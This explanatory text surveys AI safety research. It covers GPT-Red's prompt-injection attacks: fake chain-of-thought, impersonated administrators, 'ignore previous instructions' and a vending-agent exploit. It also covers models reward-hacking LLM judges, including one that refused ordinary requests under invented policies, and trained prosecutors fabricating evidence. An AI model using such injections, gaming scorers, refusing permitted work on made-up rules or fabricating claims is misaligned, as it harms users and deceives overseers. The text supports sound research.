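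The defenders also improved. On JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks, the success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, and the defender's reasoning scores hardly changed.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI uses internally, mainly to find prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model, which makes it the largest published safety training run.

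A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and change. GPT-Red may change one tool result, such as an email or a web page, or a few ordinary files. It can't change privileged files, such as the one containing a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace or edit.

GPT-Red can also try out attacks on the defender a limited number of times. After each attempt, it may see everything the defender did, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. Outsiders rarely get this much information about a commercial model, so GPT-Red has an advantage over most real attackers. This advantage helps it find weaknesses but makes its success rates a poor estimate of real-world risk.

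Repeated attempts help because each one can build on the last. Wallace's team found that, with the same number of queries, an untrained attacker had more successes when it could revise its attempts after seeing the results than when it made each attempt independently. The gap grew as the number of queries rose. GPT-Red also learned to write programs that test many variants of an attack at once.

One round of self-play has seven steps:

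1. The trainer picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one defender from a varied group.
2. It chooses a place for the attack, usually a tool result, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a secret key.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The trials don't count towards its score.
4. Programs and judging models check whether the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack scores 0.
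5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Scorers check whether the attacker reached its goal and, often separately, whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. An update adjusts the weights of both models.

The zero in step 4 removes the benefit of cheating but may not deter it. If a valid attack that fails also scores 0, an attacker that can't find a valid attack loses nothing by trying an invalid one. The checks therefore have to catch nearly every violation. Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and consider the checks highly effective, but they give no error rate.

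Some doubtful attacks did get through in related training runs. In one, the defender's instructions banned certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in a language whose characters the grading program counted as symbols. The program recorded a violation, although a reasonable person wouldn't have seen one. Wallace's team report that their attackers often exploited such edge cases.

### Training against many defenders

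Early in training, the attackers mostly told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later they found more elaborate methods. The most successful was the fake chain of thought, in which the inserted text imitates the defender's private reasoning and the defender continues from it as if the reasoning were its own. Other attacks imitated system messages or claimed to come from an administrator.

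To check whether the attacker was improving, Wallace's team tested saved versions of it against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against almost every defender, including old ones, so they hadn't just adapted to their latest opponent. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those that trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed one could revise its attacks.

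Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. It became good at attacking the defender it trained with but did worse against unfamiliar ones, and it was more likely to settle on a single strategy. They mention this without giving any data, though it fits the results of TriPlay-RL.

Self-play against a single defender often led to the same narrowing, so GPT-Red trains against many. In one experiment, an early version trained against nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed. Attacks it found for one defender didn't always work when the team replayed them against the other eight. The attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. This also suggests that a varied group of fixed defenders can provide some of the diversity that otherwise comes from retraining a single defender.

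### Comparison with human attackers

Wallace's team tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

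Wallace and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at red-teaming in general. The competition's scenarios were fixed in advance, and people may think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce. Training explains only part of the lead. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote its attack without access to the defender, and much better once it could test and revise.

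Another experiment targeted a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It did this with fabricated data that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The attacks transferred to the real agent, but the simulation was a close copy, which an outsider might not have.

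GPT-Red also competed against an untrained GPT-5.5 at stealing data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. Both could revise their attacks and apply what they learned in one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

### Effects on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. By this stage GPT-Red had finished training, and only GPT-5.6 was learning. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so that customers get the resistance to attacks without the ability to carry them out.

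On the competition scenarios, which GPT-5.6 hadn't trained on, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the three versions of the model. Attacks that came directly from the user instead of through a tool succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red's attacks may not explain all of the improvement, but a change this large on one kind of attack is hard to explain without them.

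Other tests were much harder. Wallace's team sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left whole datasets, and all tasks in which an agent writes software, out of its training and tested it on those. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, so its resistance carries over only partly to unfamiliar attacks.

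A success rate of 3.77% is also less reassuring for a model that handles many messages. The Decoder notes that a sizable number of attacks will get through if somebody makes hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 32% in ten attempts and 98% in a hundred. If the attacks instead always worked in 3.77% of the scenarios and never in the rest, repeating them wouldn't help. The effect of repeated attempts is presumably between these extremes.

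A model can resist attacks by becoming less capable or refusing more legitimate requests, so OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for both. It reports no loss of ability and says the gains in resistance didn't come from refusing ordinary requests. It also searched for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work for many different requests. According to OpenAI, this automated search used over 700,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to running a single A100 chip for about 80 years.

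OpenAI continued the same training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own tests and on 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its 2026 competitions.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, through tools: success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-Red, directly from the user: success per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
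| Gray Swan: at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-Red's success rate through tools fell to about one-eighteenth of what it had been, while Gray Swan's fell only to about a third. The two tests count success differently, but that can't explain most of the gap. More likely, a model gets better at resisting the kinds of attack that its developer's own attacker produces than at resisting attacks in general. Older human attacks are an even weaker test. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the 2025 competition's dataset (the scorer wrongly counted one as a success). Yet attacks from Gray Swan's newer collection succeeded against Sol in 27% of cases within 15 attempts.

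GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-6 Astra could find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses, and Wallace's team plan to keep training new attackers against each generation of more robust models.

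## When the controller exploits the scorer

A controller can earn more reward by exploiting the frozen model or by exploiting the scorer. An advisor that passes on the finished answer exploits the frozen model's tendency to copy, but the final answer is correct, so the score is accurate. The malware attacker that Padmakumar's team described instead exploited a scorer that counted any code as a success, so the score was wrong.

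The scorer includes all the software that turns an output into a number. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judging model's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to a set of reference ratings. One revision replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own scores, so the software selected the broken instructions as the best version.

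### Proxy score and true quality

The proxy score $\hat r(x,y)$ is the number that the scorer gives output $y$ on input $x$. The true quality $r^*(x,y)$ is how good the output is by the developer's real standard. Averaged over inputs and outputs, they are

$$\hat J = \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}[r^*(x,y)].$$

The sign of exploitation is that $\hat J$ rises during training while $J$ stays flat or falls. Researchers call it overoptimization when $J$ improves at first and then declines as $\hat J$ keeps rising. A gap between the two doesn't by itself show exploitation, because a judge that scores every answer 0.1 too high still ranks the answers correctly, and GRPO removes the extra 0.1 when it subtracts the group's mean.

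Nobody can measure quality directly on open-ended tasks, so researchers usually approximate it with a better judge than the one used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate test. Scores from both judges rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%.

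### The judge as a steered model

Any model that trains against a fixed judging model is a controller of that judge. It writes text that enters the judge's context, and its reward depends on what the judge then outputs. The answer is the message, and the judge is the frozen model. If $\pi_J(s \mid x,y)$ is the probability that the judge gives score $s$, the expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \sum_s s\,\pi_J(s \mid x, y),$$

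which has the same form as the composed policy of an advisor and its student. Training favors any answer that raises the judge's score, whether by being better or in some other way. When an advisor's reward comes from a judge, the chain has three models, and the advisor can steer the judge through the frozen model's output.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a clear case of a model exploiting its scorer, which Su's team found by accident while comparing four models under four mixtures of rewards. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained on factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared its answers with reference answers. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a set of questions it hadn't trained on. After about 400 steps, the model's SimpleQA score jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

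On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. Su's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the "correct" answers, but the results table shows it is a share of all answers. About 15% of the answers that GPT-4o accepted contained the reference. A text match can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but the untrained model had no such gap, with 5.3% marked correct and 8.0% matching.

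The model had learned to write headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of made-up context. To test whether this style alone could influence the judge, Su's team had GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's answers and then grade them again. The score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The test is imperfect because GPT-4o knows more than a model with 4 billion weights and may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. But random variation in grading can't explain the original result, since five rounds of grading the same answers gave scores between 32% and 34%.

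Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model against a 4-billion-weight judge. After 1,100 steps, the model was refusing ordinary requests, inventing a policy that forbade them and adding a note that the refusal was correct. The judge gave these answers almost the highest possible score. This is prompt injection, because the judge should only evaluate the answer but lets claims inside it influence the grade.

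### Why the shortcut comes first

Suppose a judge gives 1 point for a correct answer and, by mistake, adds 0.2 for a neat layout. The controller's message has room for only one piece of advice, and at the start of training it writes three kinds:

| Message | Share of messages | Correct answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General encouragement | 89% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A useful method | 1% | 60% | 0.60 |
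| A request for headings and bullets | 10% | 48% | 0.68 |

The layout request gets the highest score, although it makes the answers slightly worse. The controller also rarely writes a useful method, which makes the real improvement harder to find.

This rarity matters even when the method scores higher than the layout request. Suppose the method raised accuracy to 75%, giving it an average score of 0.75. The first updates reinforce each kind of message in proportion to its share times the amount by which its score exceeds the overall average, here about 0.52. This product is $0.10 \times 0.16 = 0.016$ for the layout request and $0.01 \times 0.23 = 0.0023$ for the method. The controller therefore learns the layout request first and may take a long time to discover that the method is better.

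GRPO can give a small bonus as much weight in training as a correct answer. If the frozen model fails a hard question after all four messages in a group, but one of its answers earns a bonus for neat layout, the scores might be 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The message that led to the neat answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had led to the group's only correct answer, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, would give the message an advantage of 0.15 for the neat answer, compared with 0.75 for the only correct one.

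In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. Training without a bonus raised the model's score on a health test from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

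Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which exploit a model would find. One judge in their study accepted a single opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of mathematics problems. For 14 empty patterns like this, they multiplied how often the starting model produced the pattern by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product was the first to take hold in all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge. Acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in only six.

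These patterns are very rare in an ordinary model (19 cases in 174,760 answers), so Lyu's team planted them through fine-tuning. The experiments therefore explain which weakness a model finds first, but they don't measure how often models find one. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only success in its group.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether models would exploit it. The judge that accepted the brace was 97.9% accurate, yet models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Ordinary tests contain few of the strange answers that a model may find during training.

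### Training weights, choosing samples and revising prompts

A system can exploit a scorer without any change to a model's weights. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares weight training with two alternatives. One samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The other repeatedly revises a prompt and keeps the revisions that score well.

The comparison applies weight training, selection and prompting to the five-output example described earlier, with simple formulas standing in for weight training and prompting. With the scorer that overrates the most common output, all three methods make the results worse. A second scorer overrates two rare, bad outputs. With this scorer, average true quality starts at 0.31. The stand-in for weight training raises it to 0.67, but stronger optimization lowers it to 0.40. Selection raises it to 0.68, but it then falls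 towards 0.10. The stand-in for prompting ends at 0.60.

Picking the highest-scoring sample fails because a larger batch is more likely to contain a rare output that the scorer overrates. Here, the output with the highest score is nearly worthless and has a probability of 0.5%. It appears in about 4% of batches of eight samples and over 99% of batches of a thousand. With Wahi's numbers, true quality peaks at eight samples, and at a hundred it is lower than with one.

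Prompting does well here only because its stand-in can't move far enough to concentrate on the worst output. With the first scorer, the same limited method does serious harm. No method is safest in general, because the result depends on which outputs the scorer overrates and how easily the method reaches them. The example proves that these outcomes are possible but doesn't establish how common they are with real models.

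Wahi also cites a real case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* originally reported the case, in an account of several months of automatic prompt revision for contract review and similar work. The judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

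This is a good example of the mechanism, but the numbers are weak evidence of how large the effect is. Wahi gives no figures for precision, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The two percentages also can't come from the same number of cases in any of the test suites. For example, 23.1% could be 3 of 13, but 80.0% requires the number of cases to be a multiple of five, so the judge probably graded a different number of explanations each time.

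### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy is to replace the judge with a program that checks the answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on GSM8K. A 1.5-billion-weight model started at 37.5% accuracy. Training with a program raised this to 72.9%, while training with a judge of the same size lowered it to 1.9%, even though the judge could see the correct answers. A half-billion-weight model, trained three times with each scorer, averaged 52.1% with the program and 20.7% with the judge.

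However, no such program exists for most advice, writing and research. Where one does exist, it makes exploitation harder, but it is still only a proxy, so developers have to check what it measures. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer also rewards guesses and made-up reasoning. In Ackermann's experiments, the smaller model focused too much on earning points for correct formatting, which somewhat reduced its accuracy.

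If training has to rely on a judge model, using a better one helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of criteria marked as newly met by the training judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

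The panel used the same list of criteria as the training judge, so it couldn't detect problems with the list. When strong judges compared answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model, even to one trained with the better judge. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A held-out judge therefore needs its own instructions as well as different weights. New questions alone don't help, since GPT-4o accepted Su's formatted answers on a test the model had never trained on.

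A more serious objection is that an exploit can transfer to a judge that took no part in training. The refusals in Liu's experiment also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, even after the team added warnings against such tricks to that judge's instructions. gpt-oss-120b had supplied the examples for training the smaller judge, so the two may share weaknesses. But GPT-4.1 had no such connection, and on a creative writing test it preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned for lenient judges transferred better to strict judges than prompts tuned for strict judges did to lenient ones. A high score from a held-out judge is therefore weak evidence of quality, though a low score is still a useful warning.

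Developers can also limit how far optimization goes. If $d$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the system's output probabilities have changed, and the scorer's errors span a range of at most $M$, then the average gap between proxy score and true quality can change by at most

$$M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

With $M = 1$ and $d = 0.02$, the limit is 0.1. But a strict limit also prevents real improvement. Developers usually penalize divergence instead of capping it, with mixed results. A penalty raised the accuracy of Ackermann's judge-trained model from 1.9% to 55.5%, still well below the 72.9% reached by training with a program instead of a judge. In Liu's experiments with judges that didn't reason before scoring, a penalty did not prevent exploitation.

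A limit on edits to a prompt is weaker because it restricts the text rather than the behavior. Wahi's system rejects revisions that change more than two instructions. The rule that put a fixed passage before every explanation could be written as a single instruction, so the limit would allow it. The system also reverses any revision that lowers the pass rate, but it would keep this rule, which raised that rate.

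Both Su's and Liu's teams understood what had happened only after reading the outputs. People can't read every answer, and they may also prefer neat or confident ones, but they would notice at once if a model refused to write a harmless essay. A practical way to check a controller is to run the frozen model on a small random sample of tasks, with and without the controller's messages, and have people grade both sets of outputs without seeing the judge's scores.

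## When influence becomes manipulation

A controller can get a high score for poor work by exploiting its scorer. It can also get an accurate high score by misleading the frozen model. If the reward measures how strongly the frozen model comes to believe a claim, a controller that invents evidence for the claim produces the effect being measured. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and most definitions are about people.

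### Definitions written for people

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats manipulation as one of several forms of influence. Coercion works through threats or other incentives too strong to refuse. Persuasion can be resisted, at least in theory, and is either rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception, which creates false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Someone can also manipulate a friend without saying anything false, for example by playing on the friend's fear of being alone.

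Advice is close to rational persuasion but has a different aim. An adviser wants the other person to decide well, while a persuader has already picked the decision. For a trained controller, the difference is in the reward. An adviser is rewarded when the other model answers correctly, whereas a persuader is rewarded when the other model accepts a particular claim, whether or not it is true.

El-Sayed's team also cite an earlier framework by Carroll and colleagues, which describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains the first two. A recommender system has an incentive to influence its users if, for example, it performs better when they become more predictable. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective.

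Many definitions treat covertness as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out that guilt trips are a problem for this view, because the victim often knows what is going on and is still swayed.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion, deception and coercion for models that influence other models. In persuasion, the target comes to prefer the requested action because of arguments or framing, without lies or threats. Deception feeds false information into the target's reasoning. Coercion threatens and imposes penalties. A threat can affect a model even if it doesn't suffer, because it has a task to finish and tools it depends on. The paper's "persuasion" is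 broader than El-Sayed's rational persuasion because it includes social pressure.

### Which criteria still apply to a model

A controller's incentives are easier to establish than a person's because its reward is written down as a formula. Its intent is harder to establish, but matters less because training reinforces messages for their effect on the frozen model, whether or not the controller reasoned about that effect.

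The definition of harm has to change when the target is a language model. El-Sayed et al. distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harm, which manipulation does to a person's autonomy even if the outcome is good. Nobody knows whether a language model has any autonomy to harm. But manipulating the model can harm the people who rely on it, for example when a user gets a wrong answer or a safety rule fails.

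Experimenters can test for covert influence on a model in a way they can't with a person. They can run the model again with the same message, adding the facts the controller left out and a note about the controller's goal. If the effect disappears, the message depended on concealment.

These criteria lead to different conclusions in three cases. In the first, a controller tells the frozen model that a teacher has found a mistake in its answer. There is no teacher, but the model checks its work again and its accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. This is deception under both El-Sayed's and Smith's definitions, yet the user gets better answers. El-Sayed's team cite a common philosophical view that manipulation is wrong in itself but other considerations can outweigh the wrong. That seems reasonable here, although the controller has learned to say whatever improves the answers, whether or not it is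 true.

In the second case, a controller arguing for a drug quotes the three studies that favor it and leaves out the five that don't, though every sentence it writes is true. Smith's team count a claim as false only if it contradicts the documents in the scenario, so this would pass as persuasion. But El-Sayed's team list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion. A lot depends on whether the frozen model has information that it is reading one side's case, because it can then allow for the selection.

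The third case is a meaningless string of tokens that changes the output, like the gibberish prompts that RLPrompt often finds. The string contains no claims or reasons, so it can't deceive or rationally persuade. It exploits a quirk in how the model processes text, which is the closest thing a model has to a cognitive bias. The disclosure test may miss the string, as it misses guilt trips, because telling the model about the influence won't necessarily stop it from working.

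A definition for models therefore needs two parts. A message is manipulative if it gives the frozen model a false or distorted picture of the facts, or if it affects the output in a way unrelated to reasons for that output. Manipulation in this sense can be harmless, as when a string improves a model's arithmetic. But a string that makes a model approve a fraudulent payment is as bad as a lie.

### Influence without a lie

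Selected evidence can strongly influence even a perfectly rational target that knows about the selection. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow proved this in their 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion. In the theory, a sender chooses in advance how it will gather and reveal information, and a receiver updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then acts. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies the theory to language models.

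Their best-known example involves a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% if an investigation always reveals the truth.

The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, can do better. The law requires an honest report of whatever the investigation finds, but the prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to run. The best choice always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The share of defendants it incriminates is

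$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6,$$

and the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. This is just enough for the judge, who convicts 60% of all defendants.

No investigation can do better than 60%, because a rational receiver's beliefs must average out to the starting belief. If signal $s$ appears with probability $P(s)$ and leads to belief $\mu_s$, then

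$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mu_s = \mu_0.$$

In this example, $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so if the judge convicts a share $c$ of defendants, $0.5c$ can't exceed 0.3.

The prosecutor has told no lies, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. Yet half of the people convicted are innocent. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases (30% rightly convicted and 40% rightly acquitted). Acquitting everyone without an investigation would do just as well, so only the prosecutor has benefited from the information.

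This isn't manipulation by the two-part definition, since the judge has an accurate picture and acts on reasons. It would be if the judge didn't know that the investigation incriminates innocent people 3/7 of the time. A judge who thought it never did so would become certain of guilt after an incriminating report, even though such reports would still be right only half the time.

Suppose a controller is trained with the belief shift as its reward, meaning the change in the probability that the receiver assigns to the controller's claim. If the receiver is ideal, with an accurate starting belief and full knowledge of the controller's habits, the average shift is zero because gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. The controller can therefore earn reward on average only if the receiver falls short of this ideal. The receiver may have started out too skeptical, in which case true evidence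 will correct it, or it may be too trusting.

### The argument from outcome reward

The case for expecting trained controllers to manipulate rests on three premises:

1. The reward depends only on the outcome.
2. Some misleading messages produce a better outcome than the honest messages the controller would otherwise send.
3. Training finds those messages and reinforces them.

If all three hold, a trained controller will become more misleading even if nobody wants it to. Each of them can fail.

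Designers can reward more than the outcome, as Lingam's team did by having a judge grade the advisor's strategies. But grading the steps isn't enough if the grades also measure only influence. The method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) probes the receiver's beliefs throughout the conversation and uses them to reward the persuader. Persuaders trained this way did much better than ones trained on the outcome alone, including with receivers not used in training. They also learned to diagnose the receiver's position before acting on it. This reward contains more information about influence, but a false argument that moves the receiver still gets as much reward as a true one. The argument could therefore work with a weaker first premise, that the reward ignores whether the messages are honest.

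The premise that misleading messages increase reward is doubtful when an advisor's reward comes from checking the frozen model's answers. A message that leads the model to a wrong answer gets no reward, so lying helps the advisor only in unusual cases like the imaginary teacher. The premise is much more plausible when the advisor is rewarded for leading the model to a conclusion chosen in advance.

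Smith and colleagues tested models that were instructed to influence others but not specially trained to do so. In three settings, one agent asked an overseer to approve a proposal that there were grounds to reject. The approval rate rose by 18.9 percentage points when the agent was told to persuade, 31.2 points when it was told to deceive, and 5.7 points when it was told to coerce. In the runs where the agent tried the assigned method and kept to its instructions, the increases were 17.7, 35.5 and 15.0 points.

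Part of each increase comes from asking repeatedly. An agent instructed to influence the overseer could send up to four messages, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision. This inflates all the figures but doesn't obviously explain why deception produced the largest increase. A better explanation is that the proposals were flawed, so there were few honest arguments for them. Any controller that has to argue for something false faces the same problem.

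A stronger receiver might reduce what a sender gains by lying. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. That helps only if they resist bad arguments more than good ones. Ignoring everyone would protect a model from being misled but also prevent anyone from correcting it. Bozdag and colleagues (2026) state the opposite worry in the title of their paper, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*.

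The last premise fails if the controller never writes a misleading message, because training can reinforce only what the controller sometimes produces. It also fails if honest messages score just as well and are more common. In Cheng and You's experiments, the strategies that models used most were evidence, credibility and impact. This doesn't show that the messages were honest, because the strategies were classified by type of argument and not by truth. An invented statistic would presumably have counted as evidence. Testing the argument requires a setting where somebody can check what the controller says.

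### Training a prosecutor

Wei, Desai and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton built such a setting from records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913 (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026). Each of the 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence. The controller plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list, while the frozen model plays the judge and sees only what the prosecutor writes. After each of three arguments, the judge gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. Any evidence the prosecutor presents that isn't on the list is a fabrication.

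The controllers were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and the judge was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion. Wei's team trained on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. If $\mu_0$ is the judge's starting belief in guilt and $\mu_3$ its belief after the third argument, the reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $r_f$ is a score for using the right format. Nothing in this formula rewards or penalizes honesty, although the instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

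The judge came in two versions. The neutral one started at a probability of 50%. The stubborn one started at 10% and had instructions to discount weak or vague arguments and to demand specific, well-supported proof.

After 100 training steps, the average belief shift with the stubborn judge had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller controller and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The maximum possible shift was 0.90, so the judge ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average. Over the same period, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. By the end, nearly every case contained at least one, compared with 73% of cases with the neutral judge.

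In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the judge about a handwritten note that wasn't in the file and surveillance video from a pub, although the case took place decades before pubs could have had cameras. It also said that only one of the defendants could enter the room where the bag was, but the evidence was that the key was on the outside.

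The team also checked each argument against a catalog of 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. The number of different misaligned strategies per case rose by more than 25%. This increase is much smaller than the increase in fabrications because each strategy counts only once per case, however often the prosecutor uses it. Some of the 11 are also fairly mild. "Belief coercion", for instance, means telling the judge what to believe, such as that the evidence puts the probability of guilt above 90%. It isn't coercion in Smith's sense because it involves no threat.

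The trained controllers also made up more information in two tasks they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. A controller with 14 billion weights showed the same pattern.

These results strongly support the argument from outcome reward, but the setup makes lying unusually effective. The judge is told that the prosecutor may leave evidence out but that whatever it reveals is always true. The judge also can't ask to see the file, so an invented witness works as well as a real one. The stubborn judge's demand for specific proof makes this worse, because a prosecutor with little evidence can meet it only by making something up. A receiver that could check claims, or merely had reason to doubt them, would probably have made fabrication less rewarding. The controllers also fabricated about once per case before training, so they didn't need to discover lying by chance.

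Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as both the judge and the auditor that looked for misaligned strategies. If the model can't recognize some trick, the trick would work on it as the judge and go unnoticed by it as the auditor, so the counts could miss the methods that work best. The risk is smaller for fabrications because the auditor, unlike the judge, had the list of evidence to check against.

Wei's team asked doctoral students to review the auditor's verdicts on 30 arguments, and the students agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81. But the students saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, which tends to increase agreement. The arguments also came only from untrained controllers and ones trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies, which excluded the controllers that fabricated most. Auditing error is unlikely to explain the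 large rise in fabrications, but the exact counts are less certain.

### Honest arguments also worked

Wei and colleagues then looked at which strategies correlated with large belief shifts. They analyzed 8,800 arguments from untrained and differently instructed versions of the two controllers, including some told to use just one strategy from the catalog. Because some cases are easier to win than others, and some instructions make a controller more persuasive overall, they subtracted the average effect of each case and each setup before correlating strategies with the judge's final belief.

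Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger shifts, and their use grew most during training. But several strategies that the team classed as aligned, including logical appeals and anchoring, also correlated with larger shifts. Honest persuasion could therefore earn reward too, and the reward didn't distinguish it from dishonest persuasion.

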